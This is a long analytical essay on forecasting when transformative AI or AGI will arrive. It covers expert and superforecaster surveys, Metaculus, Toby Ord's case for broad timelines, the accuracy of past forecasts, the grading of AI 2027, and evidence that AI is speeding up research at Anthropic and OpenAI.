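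*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that a predicted share of the vote isn't a probability. One panelist might answer 23% because they are certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", which would leave that scenario no chance of winning. Another might answer 23% because they expect a unanimous vote and think there is a 23% chance that it will be for "rapid". The institute corrected its report in December 2025. *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, now also says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

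The post also complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots make coffee and load dishwashers. Respondents had no option for slower progress, and the description may have changed what they counted as "slow". One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covers slower outcomes, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already come true. That is a fair defence of the answer options, but measuring how much the descriptions influenced people would require a second version of the survey with a less ambitious slow scenario.

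The AGI question of 2026 avoids the first fault, because it asks for the probability of a majority. But the answer still depends on when people recognize AGI as well as when it arrives. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040, followed by six years of argument about whether it has arrived, should answer 2046. That argument may have started already. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that in an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the website Cybernews, 22.3% thought AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The poll was small and its definition of AGI was easier to meet than LEAP's, but it shows that a panel could be divided for years over whether AGI has arrived.

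Panelists in LEAP's eighth wave also answered a question closer to transformative AI, estimating how important AI would be in 2040 on a scale by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 8 is comparable to electricity, level 9 to agriculture and level 10 to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave a 35% chance of level 9 or 10. Their AGI answers seem to imply only about a 20% chance that most of the panel will accept by 2039 that AGI exists. These answers may be compatible, because AI could match agriculture in importance without outperforming strong employees in every office job, and because the 35% is a mean, which a minority with high estimates can pull up. But the 35% is more relevant to a forecast of transformative AI than the year 2050.

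### A different crowd

On Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, about 1,800 people had forecast when developers would announce the first general AI system. Their combined estimate in early April 2026 was August 2032. To qualify, a system must have robust robotic skills and pass a Turing test in which the questioner tries to expose it as a machine, according to The Decoder's 2023 article *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

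Metaculus users expect AGI about 15 years before LEAP's superforecasters expect agreement on it, even though the Metaculus definition includes physical work and LEAP's does not. LEAP's definition is harder to meet in other ways, since it covers every non-physical occupation and limits the cost, and this may explain part of the difference. The rest probably comes from who answers. The Forecasting Research Institute recruits its panel, while Metaculus users choose to forecast AGI, and those who think it is near have more reason to be interested.

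The Metaculus date has also stopped moving earlier. It moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 in the year to July 2023. Almost three years later it was August 2032, so the expected wait had shortened only because time had passed.

### Ord's argument from disagreement

Toby Ord doesn't try to decide which of these groups is right. In the essay on broad timelines that Forethought published, he treats their disagreement as evidence about how certain anyone should be. His argument has four steps:

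1. Intelligent and well-informed people disagree about when AI will become transformative, and have gone on disagreeing even though all of them respond to the evidence.
2. None of them has clear grounds for thinking that their own judgement is better than the others'.
3. Someone who names a narrow range of years is giving the others very little chance of being right.
4. Each of them should therefore hold a distribution broad enough to take the others' views seriously.

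In support of the second step, Ord points out that when two equals disagree, the other person sees more clearly half the time. The experts also come from different fields, with evidence and rules of thumb that no single person can assess. He adds that most of them have broad distributions. In a collection of leading estimates from 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. His own 80% interval runs from 3 years away to 100 years away, with a median of 2038. He suggests that averaging the distributions of three experts who disagree would be a reasonable approach.

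Suppose Ana gives a 60% chance of transformative AI within five years and Ben gives 10%. If each trusts the other's judgment as much as their own, both should move to the average, 35%. Ben's estimate more than triples, so Ord's argument for broad timelines, which can include early dates, counts against confident sceptics as much as against people who are sure that AI will transform the world by 2030.

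Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. The whole panel's distribution therefore has about twice the variance of a typical member's, and its intervals are about 1.4 times as wide, since width grows with the square root of variance. An 80% interval of 20 years would become one of about 28. The half-and-half split covers all of the panel's questions, and the disagreement about AGI dates may well be larger. Even so, it suggests that disagreement alone can justify a range noticeably wider than a typical expert's, but not several times wider. So most of the breadth in Ord's distribution has to come from uncertainty that the experts already feel.

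If experts have already widened their published distributions to allow for disagreement, a reader who averages those distributions and then widens the result counts the disagreement twice. Forecasters can prevent this by also publishing what they would believe if they ignored everyone else's opinion.

### Whether the disputants are equals

Step 2 is the easiest to dispute. Two people are equals in this sense, or "epistemic peers", if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Someone who has seen an AI company's unpublished results has different evidence. Skill is harder to compare. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts in a tournament that began in 2022 were about equally accurate on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost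 everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months more than AI experts had.

The argument still holds if Ana and Ben don't see each other as equally good judges. If Ana thinks she is four times as likely as Ben to be the better judge, she should still come down from 60% to 50%. If Ben thinks the same about himself, he should go up from 10% to 20%. The gap between them shrinks from 50 points to 30. To keep a very narrow range, Ana would need to be nearly certain that she is the better judge, and conflicting short-term records can't justify that certainty.

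It is reasonable to give much less weight to a survey respondent who has spent five minutes on the question than to someone who has worked on it for years, even if both are excellent researchers. Ord includes the survey of AI authors in his evidence of disagreement, but the 69-year gap between its forecasts for tasks and for occupations suggests that much of the spread comes from people who had not thought about the question for long. Disagreement among people who have studied the arguments closely supports his conclusion better.

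### Shared mistakes

Averaging removes the mistakes that individuals make separately, but keeps the ones they make together. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of *r*, a survey of *n* people is only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones:

```
equivalent independent opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

n = 1,580, r = 0.1      about 10
n = 1,580, r = 0.3      about 3
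```

Nobody has measured *r* for AI timelines, but it can't be close to zero. The forecast for "every task" moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the survey after ChatGPT's release. Thousands of researchers had seen the same product and the same headlines. Todd found that superforecasters, experts and the public had all recently erred in the same direction.

Sarma and colleagues treat expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as independent methods, and argue that the signal is stronger because all three have moved towards earlier dates. The three use different calculations, but the people behind them read one another's work and react to the same new systems. Their agreement is therefore some evidence, but much weaker than three separate confirmations would be.

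Because experts can share mistakes, Ord's argument implies that the range of their opinions is only the minimum width for a forecaster's own distribution. If everyone relies on the same wrong assumption, the true date may lie outside all of their distributions, and a forecaster who covers only the disagreement will be overconfident. If the direction of the mistake is known, however, the forecaster should move the date rather than widen the range. In each round of the survey since 2016, the median date for "every task" has been earlier than in the previous one. Someone who expects the next round to be earlier again should already hold a date earlier than 2042, just as Kokotajlo should have moved his dates as soon as he expected to move them.

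### Why shared evidence doesn't bring people together

In their review, Sarma and colleagues find that disagreement about AGI often persists after people share their evidence. Different definitions of AGI explain part of it, but people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. Sarma and colleagues trace these differences to three unsettled questions: whether larger versions of today's systems can become AGI, how quickly AI will spread through the economy once it is capable enough, and how fast it will improve once it does much of the research on AI.

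How people interpret new evidence depends on their answers to these questions. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of researchers thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were enough. When a company announces that its AI now writes most of its code, the second group can reasonably treat this as a large step towards AGI, while the first may see a useful product that brings the breakthrough no closer. Both groups can apply Bayes' rule correctly to the announcement and still disagree as much as before, because they disagree about the likelihood ratio.

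A broad distribution that comes from this kind of disagreement can be unstable. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that current methods are enough. She puts the chance of transformative AI within ten years at 70% if they are and 10% if they aren't. Her overall figure is 40%, but an experiment that settled whether current methods are enough would move it to 70% or 10%. Ord is right that she should plan for both cases. She also has more to gain from looking for such an experiment than from asking another thousand people when they expect transformative AI.

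### Evidence since the essay

AI companies have handed much more of their research to AI since Ord's essay appeared in March 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development work done by AI with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour.

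This evidence has not settled the disagreement. The AI Futures Project and critics such as Tadepalli agree that research has sped up but disagree about how soon superintelligence will follow, and Ord had not changed his median by August. His case for a broad distribution holds as long as informed people differ this much after seeing the same news.

It doesn't follow that his numbers from March still hold. He put about 20% on transformative AI within five years, which is odds of 1 to 4. How far the new evidence should move him depends on the disputed questions, as some invented probabilities can illustrate. They show how likely such a rapid handoff would be on each of two views:

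| View | If transformative AI comes within five years | If it comes later | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated AI research soon leads to everything else | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Lack of data from other fields holds AI back | 40% | 40% | 1 |
| Equal trust in both | 60% | 30% | 2 |

A ratio of 2 turns odds of 1 to 4 into 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. Two-thirds of the probability would still lie more than five years away, so the distribution would remain broad, but the chance of an early arrival would be much higher than Ord gave in March.

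## How past forecasts turned out, and whether forecasters now see better

Some of the founders of AI expected machines to match people within a few decades. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who had helped write one of the first AI programs, predicted that within twenty years machines could do any work a person can. Two years later Marvin Minsky, an organiser of the Dartmouth workshop, wrote that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Few people knew the field better, and both were wrong by decades. Sceptics often conclude from cases like these that today's confident forecasts are probably wrong too.

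Past failed forecasts add very little evidence about when transformative AI will arrive. Until it arrives, every forecast whose deadline has passed must be wrong, so the record will look just as bad the day before it arrives as it did in 1985. The record shows only that transformative AI has not arrived yet, and the 12% chance that Laplace's rule gives for the next ten years already accounts for that. Treating each failed forecast as a further failure would count the same fact more than once.

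Failed forecasts matter more for judging how far to trust confident experts. Simon and Minsky were leading researchers, and they were confident when transformative AI was still about sixty years away or more. Suppose half of such researchers would sound confident in a decade like the 1960s, and all of them would in the last decade before transformative AI arrives. Their confidence would then be only twice as likely in that last decade as in the earlier one, a likelihood ratio of 2. Today's forecasters deserve more trust than that only if they have some advantage that Simon lacked.

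### Ninety-five predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, looked for signs of skill in earlier forecasts. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. The dates often differed by fifty years. Only 15 of the 95 predictions had already failed, and most of the rest were not yet due, so the accuracy of most could not be checked. Armstrong and Sotala therefore judged the forecasts mainly by how much they disagreed and how closely they resembled the failed ones.

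Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's, with 34% of the experts and 39% of the others expecting AI in 16 to 25 years. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a misread spreadsheet, and both men agreed. The column they had used to identify experts showed whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument, so Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec each appeared in both groups. The spreadsheet didn't record who was an expert. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still cites the finding as a reason for caution about forecasts.

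Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who had made them:

| Forecaster | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups seem to differ, although the data are very sparse. The difference doesn't mean the AGI researchers knew more, because people who think AGI is near have more reason to work on it. Their optimism may have come before their expertise.

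Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes–Garreau law", the suspicion that people predict AI will arrive around the time they expect to die, just in time to save them. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, 12 (22%) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the predicted dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years before and after the expected death, 17% would have fallen in that range, so the data give the suspicion almost no support.

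The predictions give some support to the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Of all 95, 34 fell between 16 and 25 years ahead, a count that doesn't depend on the misread column. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the forecast wait for machines that can do every task was also near twenty years, at 18, but it had been 45 years in 2016. If respondents had said "twenty years" out of habit, the forecast date would have moved eight years later between those two surveys. It moved 19 years earlier, so they were evidently reacting to something.

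### Better measurements

Today's forecasters have more information than Simon did. Researchers now measure the computing power that goes into AI and what the resulting systems can do, and several organisations score forecasts. AI is also closer to being transformative than it was when Simon made his forecasts.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first AI Impacts survey, argued for measuring trends in AI progress. It noted that although nobody can predict individual breakthroughs, progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy had been impressively regular over long periods, as had AI's progress at playing games and recognising images. The paper also cited a long study of politics in which experts' predictions were less accurate than crude statistical extrapolation.

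AI forecasters have since had a similar experience. In 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
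| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups had underestimated AI, though they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

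The forecasters' judgement also added little to the measurements they started from. On the 38 questions settled by mid-2025, individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. Many questions favoured the rules because they concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Even so, the measurements seem to have helped mainly by showing a trend that could be extended.

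People can do well with such a line over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which 421 people, mostly readers of the AI Digest newsletter and its posts, forecast the end of 2025:

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
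| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect largely because of the survey's timing. OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% in December 2024, while the survey was still open. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that the median respondent before o3 had expected a lower score than that for the end of 2025. Those who answered later gave much higher forecasts. A new result can therefore correct forecasts quickly, but these forecasters had not anticipated it.

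The experts on the LEAP panel had to forecast further ahead, and did worse. In a forecast quoted by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they gave even odds that AI would score 55% on FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Todd reports that AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

The panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, proved too low even sooner. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected models to score 14% on the hardest problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The survey closed on 20 December 2025, and soon afterwards the institute reported that GPT-5.2 had scored 33%. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025. The miss is real, but a commenter pointed out that the test had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2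 solved five. Earlier models had each solved only one, but together they had solved three different problems.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. Todd writes that AI reached three hours in April. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR posted the measurement, 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, on 8 May. Todd may be counting from when Anthropic presented the model. The survey ran until 11 May, so a few panelists could have seen the result before they answered.

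This forecast was low, but not absurdly. The panel's longer-range forecast is harder to explain. The median expert gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes 2.4 doublings, so even at the slow rate since 2019, with a doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach eight hours in September 2027. The experts must have either expected progress to slow sharply or not used the trend.

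Measurements of AI also become less useful as AI improves. Sarma and colleagues note that AI often comes close to the maximum score on a leading test within two years of the test's release, after which the test can show little further progress. FrontierMath has nearly reached that point, and METR has not extended its time-horizon chart since adding Mythos. Forecasters today have far better measurements than Simon did, but these work best at levels of ability that AI has already reached.

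### A shorter distance

Forecasters might also see better now because transformative AI is closer, but recent results in mathematics show that people can be very close to a milestone and still think it is decades away.

Todd reports that in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median answer for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem on the level of a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) records that in August and September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts a slightly easier question, whether AI would solve such a problem or substantially help to. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. Panelists who doubted it pointed to how rarely people solve these problems. Todd, who had argued that AGI might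 well arrive by 2030, gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

In September 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, after thousands of AI agents had worked on it in parallel for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. The survey's median forecast was off by about 28 years.

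A forecast can be reasonable even if its median is wrong by 28 years. If every year had the same chance of success, a median wait of 29 years would still leave about a 4% chance of success in the first 21 months. But a second surprise of the same kind came with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved it, and that two groups of specialists confirmed the computer-checked proof a day later. Forecasters had a warning on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker version. Yet Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, says that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

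Armstrong and Sotala had used the same hypothesis in 2012 as their example of something nobody can forecast. They distinguished grind, which needs work and money, from insight, which needs an unexpected idea. People predict grind fairly well. For example, companies' release dates for video games are often too optimistic but seldom ridiculous. Insight is much harder to predict, though Armstrong and Sotala suggested that a proof was probably not imminent, given the hypothesis's age. Gott's rule would have given an 8% chance of a proof within the next 14 years, which is how long it took.

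Simon expected a distant goal too soon, and the forecasts of 2024 were too late even though their goal was close. Being near a goal evidently doesn't help forecasters much when nobody knows what is missing. Forecasters today have a real advantage over Simon if transformative AI now requires mostly known kinds of work, such as larger data centres and more training, but they may be little better off than he was if it still requires an unknown idea. Whether it does is one of the questions researchers disagree about most, so a forecaster can't simply assume the more favourable answer.

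### Keeping score

Armstrong and Sotala expected experts to predict AI badly partly because they got no feedback. Forecasters now get feedback on short-term predictions. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023 (Prieto, 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*). The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions for the following year and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48% hit rate would be excellent calibration if the predictions were made with 50% confidence and terrible if they were made with 90%, but the report's tally doesn't include probabilities, so readers can't tell which applies.

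Feedback seems to have helped at least one forecaster. Todd scored his own forecasts in October 2026 and found two causes for their being too low. In early 2025 he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast and the slow trend. He also misjudged how test scores rise. When AI improves steadily, the odds that it solves a given problem tend to grow by about the same factor in each period, so the score climbs slowly, then quickly, then slowly again:

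```
score, if the odds of solving a problem double at every step

2%   4%   8%   14%   25%   40%   57%   72%   84%   91%
```

If a score has risen from 2% to 8% in two steps, a forecaster who expects it to gain another six points in the next two will predict 14%, but the score will reach 25%. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards, although that period is less than a year.

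The experts as a group were slower to learn. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published its finding that forecasters in the tournament had underestimated AI. Two months later it began the LEAP survey, in which the median expert's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was again far too low. Most of the panelists had not taken part in the tournament, and many may never have seen the earlier scores.

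*AI 2027* was easier to score than most long forecasts because it made many dated predictions. Its authors graded it in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), comparing how fast each quantity had moved with its pace in the scenario. AI scored 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025, compared with 85% in the scenario. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June, but its revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion. Overall, they estimated that progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

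That figure depends on some choices. The median of the 15 predictions was 84%, but seven concerned computing power, which the authors didn't want to dominate the result. Time horizons had moved at 104% of the pace in a central run of the original model, but at only 66% of the pace in the authors' published graph, which contained an error. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues graded the scenario again and got a pace of 70–90%.

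In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Stretching the calendar from its publication in April 2025 gives these dates:

```
months from April 2025 to the start and end of 2027:  21 and 33

pace 90%:   21/0.9 = 23 and 33/0.9 = 37    March 2027 to May 2028
pace 70%:   21/0.7 = 30 and 33/0.7 = 47    October 2027 to March 2029
pace 65%:   21/0.65 = 32 and 33/0.65 = 51  December 2027 to mid-2029
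```

The stretching assumes that the rest of the scenario will happen the same way, only later. Part of the rest can now be checked. The scenario predicted that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. If the 1.7-fold speed-up that the AI Futures Project calculated for Anthropic measures roughly the same thing, that prediction was close. But the scenario's most important claim is that research will keep speeding up until AI far surpasses people at everything, and grading its predictions for 2025 and 2026 can't test that.

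AI 2027 was much more accurate than most forecasts of the same period, and it erred mostly in the opposite direction, by predicting faster progress than occurred. Revenue is an exception. Todd notes that the scenario gave the leading company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Its authors' median forecasts were later than 2027, so they should have expected progress at about the rate observed, somewhat below 100% of the scenario's pace.

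### Many errors with one cause

Recent forecasts of AI's abilities have been too low, often by a wide margin, except for those in *AI 2027*, those by a few company leaders, and those for a few tests such as SWE-bench Verified. The misses share causes, so each one is not a separate reason to expect faster progress.

The four tournament results show how much this matters. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio for each result:

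```
MATH 2.3    MMLU 3.5    QuALITY 2.2    Olympiad 3.7

if the four results were independent:   2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 = about 65
if they were really a single result:    between 2 and 4
```

An observer who began by trusting both groups equally would end up 98% sure of the experts in one case and about 75% sure in the other. The right figure is probably closer to 75%, because all four results depended on language models improving quickly after 2022. Whether a person foresaw that would have determined whether they were right or wrong about all four.

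Several forecasts can be wrong because of a single mistake, which needs only one correction. Suppose someone's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were both too low because they added percentage points instead of multiplying odds. Once they fix that, their next forecast may be about right, and shortening their timeline again for each test would overshoot. If they also gave too little weight to the faster trend since 2024, that is a second mistake and needs its own correction. But later forecasts won't necessarily be too low as well. A shortage of chips or money could slow AI in many areas at once, and a panel that had learned to raise all its forecasts would then be too high on all of them.

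### From test scores to a changed world

Forecasters did well on the economy as a whole. Todd reports that most of them, himself included, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. This was an easy forecast, since it only required them to predict that both would go on roughly as before. Its success also gives little reason to prefer one AGI timeline to another, because Todd thought AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility and still wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while.

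Forecasters were less accurate about how much people would use AI. Most expected it to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. This revenue is some evidence that AI is getting better at more than tests, since customers pay for AI they can use. But $100 billion is less than a thousandth of world output, so revenue can exceed forecasts for several years before it has a visible effect on economic growth.

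Forecasters disagree about what test results imply for the wider economy. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a founder of the AI company Mechanize, who expects AGI to take several decades. Much of their disagreement is over how strongly high scores on these tests indicate progress towards AGI. If Erdil is right that they are weak evidence, a saturated test is no reason to forecast AGI sooner, and it may even show that the test was a poor guide to progress.

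The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that most of the evidence about AI's reasoning comes from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and that experts disagree about whether the ability carries over to other fields. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* considers the possibility that AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky replies, in effect, that the methods should work for anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. If so, the results in mathematics are good evidence that AI research will speed up, but weaker evidence about how soon AI will run a hospital or a government.

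In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, but the difference was too small to mean anything. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the settled questions had no clear relation to how dangerous people thought AI or anything else would be by 2100.

Rapid progress is evidence against the longest timelines. Suppose an observer trusts three forecasters equally. One expects transformative AI around 2030, one around 2040 and one around 2065, and they had given the test results of 2026 a probability of 70%, 60% and 20%. After seeing the results, the observer should give the forecasters weights of 47%, 40% and 13%. These numbers are invented, but the real results are similar in that they are strong evidence against the view that AI would barely improve and hardly distinguish 2030 from 2040.

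Good short-term forecasters can also be quite confused about the long term. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, compares answers that the superforecasters gave during and just after the tournament. Their median chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year was 3% for the period before 2100 but 3.8% for the period before 2070, though the earlier deadline can't be more likely to be met. They also gave about a 20% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050, but only a 13% chance that AGI would exist by 2070. The definitions differed, and the later survey offered no reward for accuracy, but people with a settled view would be unlikely to give such answers.

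More of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the five AI experts who answered gave it 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine (9% to 1%). If he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters only slightly, by a factor of 1.09 (99% to 91%).

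## What people inside AI companies know that others do not

Most of the forecasters who underestimated AI worked from public information. People at AI companies also see models that nobody outside has used, data on how much AI speeds up their own research, and plans for the next training runs. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* uses Anthropic's test scores to show how much this can matter. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Including the company's unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold. It also makes it hard to defend the view, arguable from the public models alone, that Claude Mythos was a single jump and progress has otherwise kept its old pace.

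### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outsiders mostly have to take AI companies' word for what happens inside them. An exception is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff examined test scores for unreleased models, training compute, gains in algorithmic efficiency and the use of AI agents, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

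METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025 this index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

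METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a speed-up of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues attributed the same speed-up to AI when they moved their forecasts earlier. Researchers at Anthropic still used AI mostly as an assistant, and AI could not yet by itself make the most important contributions to training a model.

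Toby Ord makes a good objection to the test scores, which is that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR also gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, which could mean that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals or that it tunes its models less closely to the tests. Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result, but he was convinced after checking the comparison against public data.

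The index may also be a poor measure of the work that matters, because it covers tasks that are easy to grade and models are approaching the maximum score on many of its tests. These limitations could hide progress as well as exaggerate it. METR points out that mathematics scores have not started rising much faster, although AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

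Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but added that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure which was right.

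### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI publishes measurements of its own work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November 2026, it estimated that its agents had completed, without any help, 46% of the two- to four-hour tasks that researchers gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

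OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met an earlier goal, an "automated research intern". OpenAI chose and defined this goal, and judged its own success. By its definition, an intern carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition allows people to step in, as they had at least once on more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed over the previous six months. The goal is therefore easier to meet than its name suggests.

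OpenAI's figures can serve as a rough check on its target. If the odds of success keep growing at the same rate:

```
odds of success in March       23 : 77 = 0.30
odds of success in October     46 : 54 = 0.85, so they double every 4.6 months

odds at a 90% success rate     90 : 10 = 9
doublings still needed         log2(9 / 0.85) = 3.4
time needed                    3.4 × 4.6 = 16 months, so February 2028
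```

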